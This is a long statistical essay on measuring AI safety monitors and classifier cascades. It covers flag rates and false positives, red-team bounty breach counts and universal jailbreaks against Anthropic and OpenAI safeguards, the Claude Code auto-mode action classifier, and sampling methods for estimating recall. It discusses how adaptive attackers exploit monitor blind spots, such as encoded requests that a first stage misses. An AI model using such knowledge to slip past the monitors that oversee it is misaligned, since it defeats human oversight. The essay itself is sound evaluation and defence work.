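WildChat may be too easy a source of negatives. Although the thresholds gave every detector the same flag rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did. Chemists and biologists could therefore see a much higher false-positive rate than the average user.

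### What a flag rate reveals

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the newest version in a shadow deployment on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the system scored exchanges but didn't act on the scores. It flagged 0.05% of the exchanges.

A flag rate bounds the FPR of the whole system just as an escalation rate bounds that of the first stage. The false alarms can't outnumber all the flags, and the true alarms can't outnumber the positives. With π for the base rate and φ for the flag rate, this gives

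$$\frac{\varphi-\pi}{1-\pi} \le \text{FPR} \le \frac{\varphi}{1-\pi} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\varphi} \le \frac{\pi}{\varphi}$$

| Base rate | FPR, if φ = 0.05% | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0499% to 0.05% | 0 to 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% to 0.05% | 0 to 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% to 0.05% | 0 to 20% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0 to 0.05% | 0 to 100% |

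If fewer than one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the flag rate therefore gives the FPR to within 2%, without any labels. It does not determine precision, because the 500 exchanges flagged per million could all be innocent questions or could include 10 real attempts to build a weapon.

Anthropic's announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries. The two denominators are nearly equal if harmful queries are rare, but calling the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries still treats every flag as a false alarm.

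The announcement also describes the result as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. But the team's rebuilt version of that design flagged only 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is 32%. The newest version's flag rate is about a third higher than the exchange classifier's and about two fifths higher than that of the cascade of two language models. The five-fold gap between 0.38% and 0.073% for essentially the same design suggests that thresholds, traffic and implementation details affect a flag rate at least as much as the architecture does.

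The four rates in the table also come from different periods, and probably from users of different models. Cunningham and colleagues describe the measurement as a month of shadow running in one place and as the first week after deployment in another. The difference matters because no one is blocked during shadow running. Once blocking starts, a chemist may rephrase an innocent question three times and trigger three more flags, and an attacker may give up or find a way around the block.

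### Counting breaches

Live traffic contains too few known attacks to measure recall, so Anthropic paid red-teamers to break each version. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions, in this case eight. The largest reward was between 25,000 and 35,000 US dollars, depending on the campaign. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability (called a serious breach here) if it got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

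If breaches occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The intervals below are the Poisson counterpart of Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Version | Queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
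| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the newest version is the most robust they evaluated. Its rate is indeed the lowest, but all four intervals overlap widely. To compare the newest version with the oldest, take the 14 breaches they had between them. The newest received 22% of the queries, so if both were equally vulnerable, each breach had a 22% chance of being one of its own. The probability that it would have at most one of the 14 is

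$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

A difference this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The data are compatible with the newest version being anywhere from 150 times less vulnerable than the oldest to 1.8 times more vulnerable. More red-teaming would have helped show whether the difference was real. If the last campaign had run for 695,000 queries and found three breaches, close to the number its measured rate predicts, the probability of a difference that large appearing by chance would have been 0.01.

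There is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. Together, the three versions that do so had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.045 against the oldest version. This is suggestive at best, because the calculation pools three different systems after the results were known.

The comparison of the exchange classifier with the cascade of two language models is the closest these campaigns come to testing whether a low-compute first stage lets attackers through. The two rates are almost identical, and Cunningham and colleagues describe them as matching. But with only seven breaches across both systems, the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from one-sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's. The final classifiers also differed, so a better second stage in the cascade may have offset attacks missed by the first.

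All these calculations treat queries as independent, which they are not. A red-teamer sends thousands of related queries while refining one idea, and someone who has found one breach is more likely to find another. If the 13 breaches of the oldest version came from seven people, counting people instead of breaches raises the p-value from 0.15 to 0.44.

For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and moved more of the reward to the most universal attacks. The sample questions probably made the later systems easier to break, while the new rewards may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that worked on only six questions. The number of queries is uncertain because it covers only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That rule excludes people who used the program for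 free access to the model, but it would also exclude a red-teamer whose attempts were rarely refused.

A bounty program can also miss strategies that other attackers find. No participant found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two language models, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

#### Time to a breach

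The time needed to find a breach measures the work an attack takes more directly than a query count does, and it also indicates how long the operator has to notice the attempt. By this measure, the newest version has no clear advantage. Its one breach took 30 hours, compared with a mean of 33 hours for the cascade of two language models and 100 hours for the only strategy that got all eight questions answered against the exchange classifier.

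Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the shortest time to breach each version, which was longest for the newest, but the shortest time tends to fall as the number of breaches rises. If breach times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 hours for every version, the shortest time would average 2.3 hours for a version with 13 breaches, 6 hours for one with 5, and 30 hours for one with a single breach, even though all the versions were equally hard to break.

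These times also leave out everyone who tried and failed. Dividing the total hours by the number of breaches includes them. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version and achieved one serious breach, a rate of one per 1,736 hours, with a 95% interval from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

Red-teaming hours are hard to compare, though, because some people find jailbreaks faster than others. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI organized 1,375 hours of red-teaming against the second tier of its cybersecurity monitor. Participants found six universal jailbreaks, an average of one per 229 hours, and the more skilled groups needed less time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then found one in about ten hours. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards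 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed those safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

### Recall against people who adapt

Recall is an average over kinds of attack, just as the FPR is an average over kinds of negatives. Attackers have a reason to switch to whatever gets through, while harmless users have no reason to switch to requests that cause false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches only 20% of one kind of attack and 99% of all others, and that kind makes up 1% of the attacks in the test set. Its measured recall is 98.2%. Once attackers discover and share this weakness, recall on new attacks could fall to 20% with no change in the monitor or its FPR.

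A test on old attacks is especially uninformative about a cascade's lightweight first stage, which is usually easier to fool than the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their cascade of two language models so that the vast majority of past red-team examples would reach the final classifier. A high r₁ on those examples therefore results from the choice of threshold, and r₁ could be much lower for an attack designed to fool the first stage.

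Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than a separate classifier, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal activations. If so, replacing the small language model with a probe made the cascade harder to fool as well as reducing the compute it needs. One breach in 198,000 queries is too little evidence to confirm this. A more direct test would be to tell red-teamers which stage stopped them. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It gave four private organizations feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

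Replaying old attacks against a new monitor tends to make the monitor look better than it is. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reports that red-teamers on a public platform submitted 277 successful jailbreaks from 28,367 attempts. Reviewers sorted the successful jailbreaks into six groups and examined ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out to be harmless. With no misses, recall is above 94% if the 58 are treated as independent attacks, but only above 54% if they are treated as six methods. Neither figure measures recall against people who can see the monitor's decisions and work around them.

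#### One try and many tries

An attacker who fails can try again, so recall per message may give a poor idea of how well a system withstands a persistent person. The UK institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex got forbidden answers to 77.8% of OpenAI's test requests within 200 tries each. If every try had the same independent chance q of success, then

$$1-(1-q)^{200} = 0.778 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.75\%$$

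On that assumption, the safeguards stopped more than 99% of attempts but still failed on over three quarters of the requests. Some requests were surely easier than others, so q would vary.

Repeated tries also make an attacker easier to detect, because OpenAI counts flags per account and can send an account to human reviewers. An attacker who needs 130 tries and sets off the monitor on one in ten of them has 13 flags, far more than an ordinary user. During the GPT-5 campaign, the system blocked participants once every four messages on average.

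But counting by account also raises the FPR. At an FPR of 0.05% per exchange, a user with 1,000 harmless exchanges in a month has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Acting on the first flag would catch many heavy users, so operators also have to set the number of flags that triggers a review.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI publishes separate test results for the two tiers of its monitors, the topic classifier and the reasoning model that follows it. It introduced this design for biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and reused it for GPT-5 without retesting the monitor. GPT-5.3-Codex has a similar monitor for cybersecurity.

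The test sets for the second tier contain an unknown share of positives. Once a reader assumes a share, the published figures imply an FPR:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{recall} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

| Second tier | Recall | Precision | FPR, if 10% of test items were positive | FPR, if 20% were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 5% | 11% |
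| GPT-5.3-Codex, user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 31% | 70% |

If the monitor in the last row does better than chance, fewer than 24% of the test responses were positive, because a monitor that flagged at random would have a precision equal to the share of positives.

These precisions don't predict precision on live traffic, because OpenAI built the tests from attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and from borderline cases between permitted and forbidden help. Recall on ordinary attacks should be higher, and the FPR on ordinary conversations much lower. OpenAI still lists limited precision among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, warning that false positives create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem for reviewers and can delay the detection of real attackers.

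OpenAI tested the first tier on data that resemble live traffic, with labels from a model. The biology classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, counting any conversation about biology as a positive. It therefore escalates 1.3 conversations (recall divided by precision) for every one about biology. If 2% of traffic concerned biology, the second tier would receive 2.6% of traffic. The second tier's workload therefore depends on how popular the subject is and hardly at all on how many people misuse it.

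Multiplying 96.0% by 83.8% to get 80% does not give the recall of the cascade. The first figure would have to be the share of *harmful* conversations that the first tier escalates, which could be above 96%, because many harmful requests are plainly about biology, or far below it if attackers disguise the subject. The 83.8% would also have to be measured on harmful conversations that the first tier had escalated.

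SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra as a whole, including the model's own refusals. The safeguards stopped 82.9% of requests that should be refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also stopped 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Recall rose by a quarter, while the likelihood ratio fell from about 66 to 18. If one in 1,000 requests should be refused, and the requests are otherwise like those tested, precision would drop from 6.2% to 1.7%. The recall figures alone don't show this loss of precision, though OpenAI may reasonably accept it when a missed request could contribute to a biological attack.

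OpenAI publishes no live flag rate for these monitors. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* tells developers to expect the cybersecurity safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

### A cascade that checks an agent's actions

Anthropic uses another cascade in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action such as deleting files or sending data to a server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages that run the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same text. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding.

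| Test data | First stage | Whole cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Here the second prompt cleared about 95% of the first one's false alarms, even though Noumi and colleagues dismissed two prompts to one model as a single detector with added delay. Much of that improvement must come from the reasoning and from deliberately setting the first stage to err on the side of flagging, but a team evidently doesn't always need a second model.

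The second stage also accounts for most of the misses. The cascade let through 17% of dangerous actions, and about 10 of those 17 percentage points were actions that the first stage caught and the second stage released. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user, an error that a more sensitive first stage would not fix.

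Based on 52 dangerous actions, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. The false-positive rate is better established. If the cascade blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, its precision is 17% when one action in 1,000 is dangerous and 2% when one in 10,000 is. A false alarm does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

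In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce the same rate, since at an FPR of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

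The company also measured recall by planting positives. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a command they considered clearly dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and the testers refused 143 (14%). Because both judged the same commands, their decisions can be compared case by case. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that the testers refused. Its recall may be lower on subtler commands.

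Recall also rose after red-teaming. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that worked. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, where actions are less malicious.

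The study of paid testers also provides evidence from computer work, which Axelsson lacked, that people stop paying attention after many false alarms. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may stay alert longer.

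## Estimating precision and recall from sampled live traffic

An operator can estimate a cascade's precision on live traffic, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, by having people read the flagged items or a random sample of them. Recall is harder to estimate because the positives that the cascade missed are among the items that nobody read.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers often have a definitive diagnosis only for patients whose screening test was abnormal. Calculating recall from those patients overestimates it, an error known as verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate this in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* with an invented cancer scan of 500 people. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy,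 and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among people with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

Begg and Greenes (1983) correct this by assuming that people without a biopsy have cancer as often as people with the same scan result who had one. Scaling each group up to its full size gives

$$\text{recall} = \frac{100 \times \frac{50}{75}}{100 \times \frac{50}{75} + 400 \times \frac{5}{40}} = \frac{67}{117} = 57\%$$

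The estimated FPR also falls, from 42% to 9%.

The correction is valid only if nothing except the test result influences who gets checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that precision needs no correction under the same condition. A monitor's operator would violate the condition by choosing which cleared conversations to read based on user reports. Reported conversations probably contain a higher share of positives than other cleared ones, so scaling up from them would overstate the number of misses. Having a program pick conversations at random within each group avoids the problem.

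Even when the condition holds, the corrected recall depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because no cancers were found among the test-negative women who were checked, but a single cancer in that group would have lowered it to 70%. A good cascade misses few positives, so its audits will usually have this weakness too.

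### Sampling each part of the cascade

A cascade sorts traffic into three groups: items it flagged, items it escalated but then cleared, and items it never escalated. In stratified sampling, the operator draws a separate random sample from each group and weights each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection. If people label one in ten items from a group, each label counts for ten items. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* takes a similar approach, extending the Begg and Greenes correction to patients who took several screening tests.

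Suppose a cascade processes 1,000,000 items in a month, and the operator labels 15,500 of them:

| Group | Items | Labeled | Positives found | Weight of each label | Estimated positives | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Escalated, then cleared | 54,500 | 5,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 22 | 69 |
| Never escalated | 945,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 | 283 |

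Precision is 200 / 500 = 40%, with no sampling error, because people read every flagged item. The weighted estimate of recall is 200 / 222, or 90%. Ignoring the weights would give 200 / 202, or 99%.

The audit found no positives in a sample of 10,000 items, but by the rule of three, there could still be as many as 283 among the full 945,000. Recall would then be only 200 / 505, or 40%. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, even if the estimate of 22 for the middle group is exactly right.

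Most of this uncertainty comes from items the first stage never escalated. If the middle group contained 69 positives and the last group none, recall would still be 74%. Labeling all 54,500 items in the middle group would barely narrow the range. Labeling another 10,000 never-escalated items without finding a positive would raise the lower end of the range from 40% to 55%. Raising the lower end to 80% would take nearly 100,000 labels from that group, or about 1,600 hours at one minute each. A single positive among the first 10,000 would count as 94.5 positives and cut the estimated recall from 90% to 63%.

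The final classifier had an estimated recall of 90% on the positives that reached it, but the first stage may have escalated anywhere from 44% to 100% of all positives.

Stratifying is still much better than sampling from all traffic at random. If there were 222 positives in the million items, a random sample of 15,500 would contain three or four of them. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall grows in inverse proportion to the base rate:

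$$\text{labels needed} \approx \frac{\text{recall}\,(1-\text{recall})}{(\text{standard error})^2 \times \text{base rate}}$$

To estimate a recall of 90% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the operator would need 36 positives. At 222 positives per million, finding them would take about 162,000 labels.

### Choosing items by their scores

Some never-escalated items scored just below the first threshold and others scored near zero. Missed positives are probably more common among the higher scores, so importance sampling gives items that are more likely to be informative a higher chance of selection. As before, weighting each label by the inverse of that chance keeps the estimate correct on average.

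Suppose the 945,000 items contain 100 positives, and 90 of them are among the 45,000 items with the highest scores. Labeling 10,000 items at random would estimate the number of positives with a standard error of 97. Labeling 5,000 random items from the top 45,000 and 5,000 from the rest would reduce the standard error to 51. Random sampling from all the items would need more than three times as many labels to match that. Splitting the labels this way helps more when the score ranks the missed positives higher.

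Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, give a formula for the best selection probabilities. Their subject is record linkage, which means finding entries in two databases that refer to the same person or product. If p(x) is the probability that item x is positive and R is the recall, then for estimating recall the formula reduces to

$$q(x) \propto \begin{cases} R\,\sqrt{p(x)} & \text{if the detector did not flag } x \\ (1-R)\,\sqrt{p(x)} & \text{if it did} \end{cases}$$

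An unflagged item with a 1% chance of being positive should therefore be ten times as likely to be sampled as one with a 0.01% chance. Nobody knows p(x) or R in advance, so their program starts from the detector's scores and updates its estimates as labels come in. They report that it needed up to 83% fewer labels than other sampling methods, in data with about 3,000 negatives per positive. In the 2020 experiments, updating the estimates helped less when the original scores were accurate.

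#### When the score is blind to some positives

Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 missed positives belong to a kind of attack that the first stage doesn't recognize, such as requests written in code. They score like ordinary traffic and are scattered among the 900,000 low-scoring items. A sample of 5,000 from that group has a 76% chance of containing none of them. Although the method is right on average, in most audits the operator would estimate about half the true number of misses, and the standard error would not reflect the missing half. In the other audits, the sample would include at least one of these attacks, and its weight of 180 would make the estimate far too high.

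*Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) estimated classifiers' error rates by choosing items the classifier was unsure about. For a spam filter, 70 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 200 random ones, although positives were common in that test, with spam making up about 75% of the emails. For a type of classifier that was extremely confident even when wrong, the method did worse than random sampling because the method rarely selected the confident mistakes. *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (2010), by the same group, extended the approach to F-measures, the family of scores that includes F1.

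All these methods require every item that could affect the result to have some chance of being selected. Marchant and Rubinstein found that their own formula can give some of these items zero probability, so they mix in a share of purely random draws. The estimate then approaches the true value as labels accumulate, but it may need a very large number of them. For example, if a million items contain 50 hidden positives and 1,000 of 10,000 draws are random, there is a 95% chance that the random draws include none of those positives.

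*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai et al., 2021) instead samples only from the highest-scoring images. It tests image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data, using fewer than 300 labels. This sampling slightly biases the estimates, because it misses positives with lower scores, but makes them much less noisy. The paper reports needing up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. That may be a good trade for photographs, where nobody is trying to evade the classifier. In the cascade above, which flags 500 items, the method would draw all 300 labels from the 9,000 highest-scoring items, so it would never check an item that the first stage had failed to escalate.

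### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers routinely run a version of this audit. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which it often finds with search terms. In an elusion test, lawyers review a random sample of the documents the search did not return, called the null set. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (FindLaw), a 2023 order in a patent dispute, describes one such test. Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, the court's special master for document disputes, applied that rate to a null set of 662,502 documents and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

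O2COOL then proposed another search term, which found 28 documents in the null set, all relevant. None had been in the sample, which Favro saw as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten, and finding 28 more is consistent with an estimate of 530. Random sampling was suited to estimating how many relevant documents remained, rather than finding them as the search term did. Favro had a better reason for ordering Deal Genius to review the 50 documents returned by a further search term, since the work was trivial.

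The order gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate that the parties might agree to accept. Such a limit is useless when positives are rare, because a search that finds nothing will pass if fewer than 2% of all documents are relevant. In the million-item cascade, an elusion rate of 2% would mean 18,900 missed positives, compared with 200 caught.

Estimating recall from an elusion rate also requires the number of relevant documents found, which may be wrong too. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that reviewing only an elusion sample can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant, which together with the elusion sample cover the same three groups as in a cascade.

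### An audit of malicious agent skills

Liu and colleagues audited part of their search for malicious agent skills, which shows how much can depend on the part left out. The skills fall into three groups, depending on whether the static stage picked them as candidates and whether sandbox tests and human review then confirmed them as malicious:

| Group | Skills | Audit | Estimated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
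| Confirmed | 157 | two reviewers examined each | 157 |
| Candidates, not confirmed | 4,130 | random sample of 413 | about 78 |
| Dropped by the static stage | 94,093 | none | unknown |

Two researchers judged that eight of the 413 sampled skills (1.9%) were attacks the sandbox had missed because they needed more than one session to take effect. This scales up to about 78 missed attacks, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 156. Recall among the candidates would then be 157 / (157 + 78), or 67%.

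This figure depends on a doubtful definition of a positive. Liu and colleagues classified another 93.2% of the sample as dormant malware, meaning skills with harmful behavior that the 60-second sandbox test did not trigger. Counting these as positives would add about 3,850 and lower recall among the candidates to 4%. About 95% of the static stage's candidates would then be malicious, which is hard to believe, since they added the sandbox because static patterns can't reliably distinguish malicious skills from legitimate ones. They also report that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox but were not confirmed as malicious by human reviewers were harmless tools. The dormant category probably includes many skills that could do harm but are not malicious.

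The larger gap is the 94,093 skills that the static stage dropped. The researchers examined some of these, but only to assemble the 150 harmless skills in their test set, and they replaced 12 skills because the two reviewers disagreed about them. Even if we ignore those 12 and treat the 150 as a random sample with no malicious skills, the upper limit on the malicious share of the dropped skills is 2%, or nearly 1,900 skills. Recall for the whole pipeline could then be as low as 7%. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the dropped skills is malicious, the researchers would need to find none in a random sample of about 3,000. That is seven times as many as the audit covered, and up to 94 malicious skills could still remain.

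### When the labels are wrong

So far, we have assumed that every label is correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 1% of negatives as positive. In 10,000 random items with a base rate of 0.1%, they would mark about 100 negatives as positive along with the 10 real positives, and the measured base rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

The effect on recall is worse, because wrong labels in the never-escalated group carry the largest weight. In the million-item audit, about 100 of the 10,000 labels from that group would be false positives, each counting as 94.5 missed positives. Together with about 50 more in the middle group, they would reduce estimated recall from 90% to 2%. Three extra positives among the 500 flagged items would raise estimated precision only from 40% to 40.6%.

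The simplest remedy is for a second, more careful reviewer to check every item marked positive, about 350 in this example. That removes most of the false positives but can't recover positives that the original reviewers overlooked. Giving flagged items to experts and the rest to less qualified reviewers or a language model may also bias the estimates. In medicine, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for patients with positive results than for the others leads to overestimates of both recall and specificity.

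#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A language model can label far more items than people can, and its error rates can be measured on a smaller set with human labels. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed how to use those rates to correct the share of items marked positive. In the form given by *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026),

$$\text{corrected base rate} = \frac{\text{share marked positive} - \text{grader's FPR}}{\text{grader's recall} - \text{grader's FPR}}$$

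*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the share marked positive as the correctly marked positives plus the wrongly marked negatives, then solving for the base rate. The formula requires a grader that does better than chance.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a grader with 90% recall and a 1% FPR marks 1.089% of items as positive, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the operator had measured the FPR as 0.9%, the formula would return 0.21%, and if they had measured it as 1.1%, the result would be slightly below zero. The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one can be larger than the difference between them.

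Measuring an FPR of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 human-labeled negatives. The corrected base rate then has a standard error of about 0.11 points, which is larger than the base rate. If people instead labeled 9,900 random items and counted the positives, the standard error would be 0.03 points, so in this case human labels give a more precise estimate when used directly than when used to calibrate the grader.

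*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the calibration labels between positives and negatives to shorten the confidence interval. For this grader, the best ratio would be about 330 negatives per positive.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking Youden's J, the grader's recall minus its FPR, before trusting a correction. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows as 1/J², and the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. Checking J is good advice for ordinary benchmarks, but it isn't sufficient when positives are rare. The correction for the grader above is useless at a base rate of 0.1%, even though its J of 0.89 looks excellent.

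Reusing a calibration is also risky. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, the same grader had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one calibration for both models could lead an evaluator to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. A grader probably also makes more errors on a cascade's escalated items than on ordinary traffic, because escalated items resemble harmful ones. An operator should therefore calibrate the grader separately in each group. If the grader's FPR on the 54,500 cleared items were 0.1 percentage points higher than assumed, the audit would count about 60 missed positives that don't exist.

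#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the machine labels only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. In the version called PPI++, as Fiedler presents it,

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,\big(\text{machine rate on all items} - \text{machine rate on the human-labeled items}\big)$$

If the grader marks a larger share of the human-labeled sample than of traffic as a whole, the formula lowers the estimate. The grader's systematic errors affect both of these rates equally and cancel out, as long as the human-labeled items are a random sample of the same traffic. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. Fiedler finds that it works better with poor graders than the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

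With many more machine labels than human ones, the best λ removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between the two kinds of label. That correlation depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | Grader's recall | Grader's FPR | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.01% | 81% |

On a balanced benchmark, using the grader reduces variance as much as having five times as many human labels. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same grader helps only as much as having 8% more human labels, because most of the items it marks positive are false positives. Setting λ to 1, as the original version of the method does, would make the variance ten times larger than with human labels alone. To be useful at this base rate, a grader needs an FPR well below the base rate itself.

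A grader with an FPR of 1% is more useful for choosing which items people read. Suppose it labels 100,000 random never-escalated items from the million-item example. It would wrongly flag about 1,000, which people could check. If none were positive, the upper limit on missed positives *that the grader can detect* would be 28 in the whole group, compared with 283 from the original 10,000 human labels. To turn that into a limit on all missed positives, the operator would need to know the grader's recall on positives the first stage missed, but the audit has found none to test it on.

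## How to report a cascade's performance

Outsiders cannot judge a detector from its accuracy, precision and recall alone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* requires online platforms to publish all three for each automated moderation system. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first figures that the largest social media companies published in the regulation's format, for the second half of 2025.

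Every error is either a missed positive or a false alarm, so the three figures together determine the share of positives among the items they describe:

$$\pi = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{(1-\text{recall}) + \text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
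| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's system caught about one in 670 of the items that broke the rules. A system that never removed anything would have had the same accuracy to two decimal places. TikTok's figures seem to come from a set in which nearly everything broke the rules, so its precision is a poor estimate of precision on ordinary posts. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe the same set of items, because the first two imply at most 11 errors per 100 items and the third implies 16. The Commission may have added to the confusion by asking in its instructions for recall "for automatically removed content", since recall also depends on content that nobody removed.

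### What to report

To judge a cascade, a reader needs at least these seven things:

1. Raw counts for each stage, with the final classifier's rates measured on escalated items. Counts prevent confusion over names. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from several safety monitors were false and calls this a high "false-positive rate", but it is one minus the precision.
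2. How the operator collected and labeled the positives and negatives, and what counts as one item. Error rates depend on this choice. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. It flagged 5.8% of harmless messages made by minimally editing harmful ones, 1.3% of ordinary messages on the same topics, and none of 358 warnings, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages.
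3. How the operator set the thresholds, and on which data. A threshold can give a different FPR on other data. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another collection of chatbot conversations.
4. The escalation rate on live traffic and the cost of each stage. Together they determine what the cascade costs to run.
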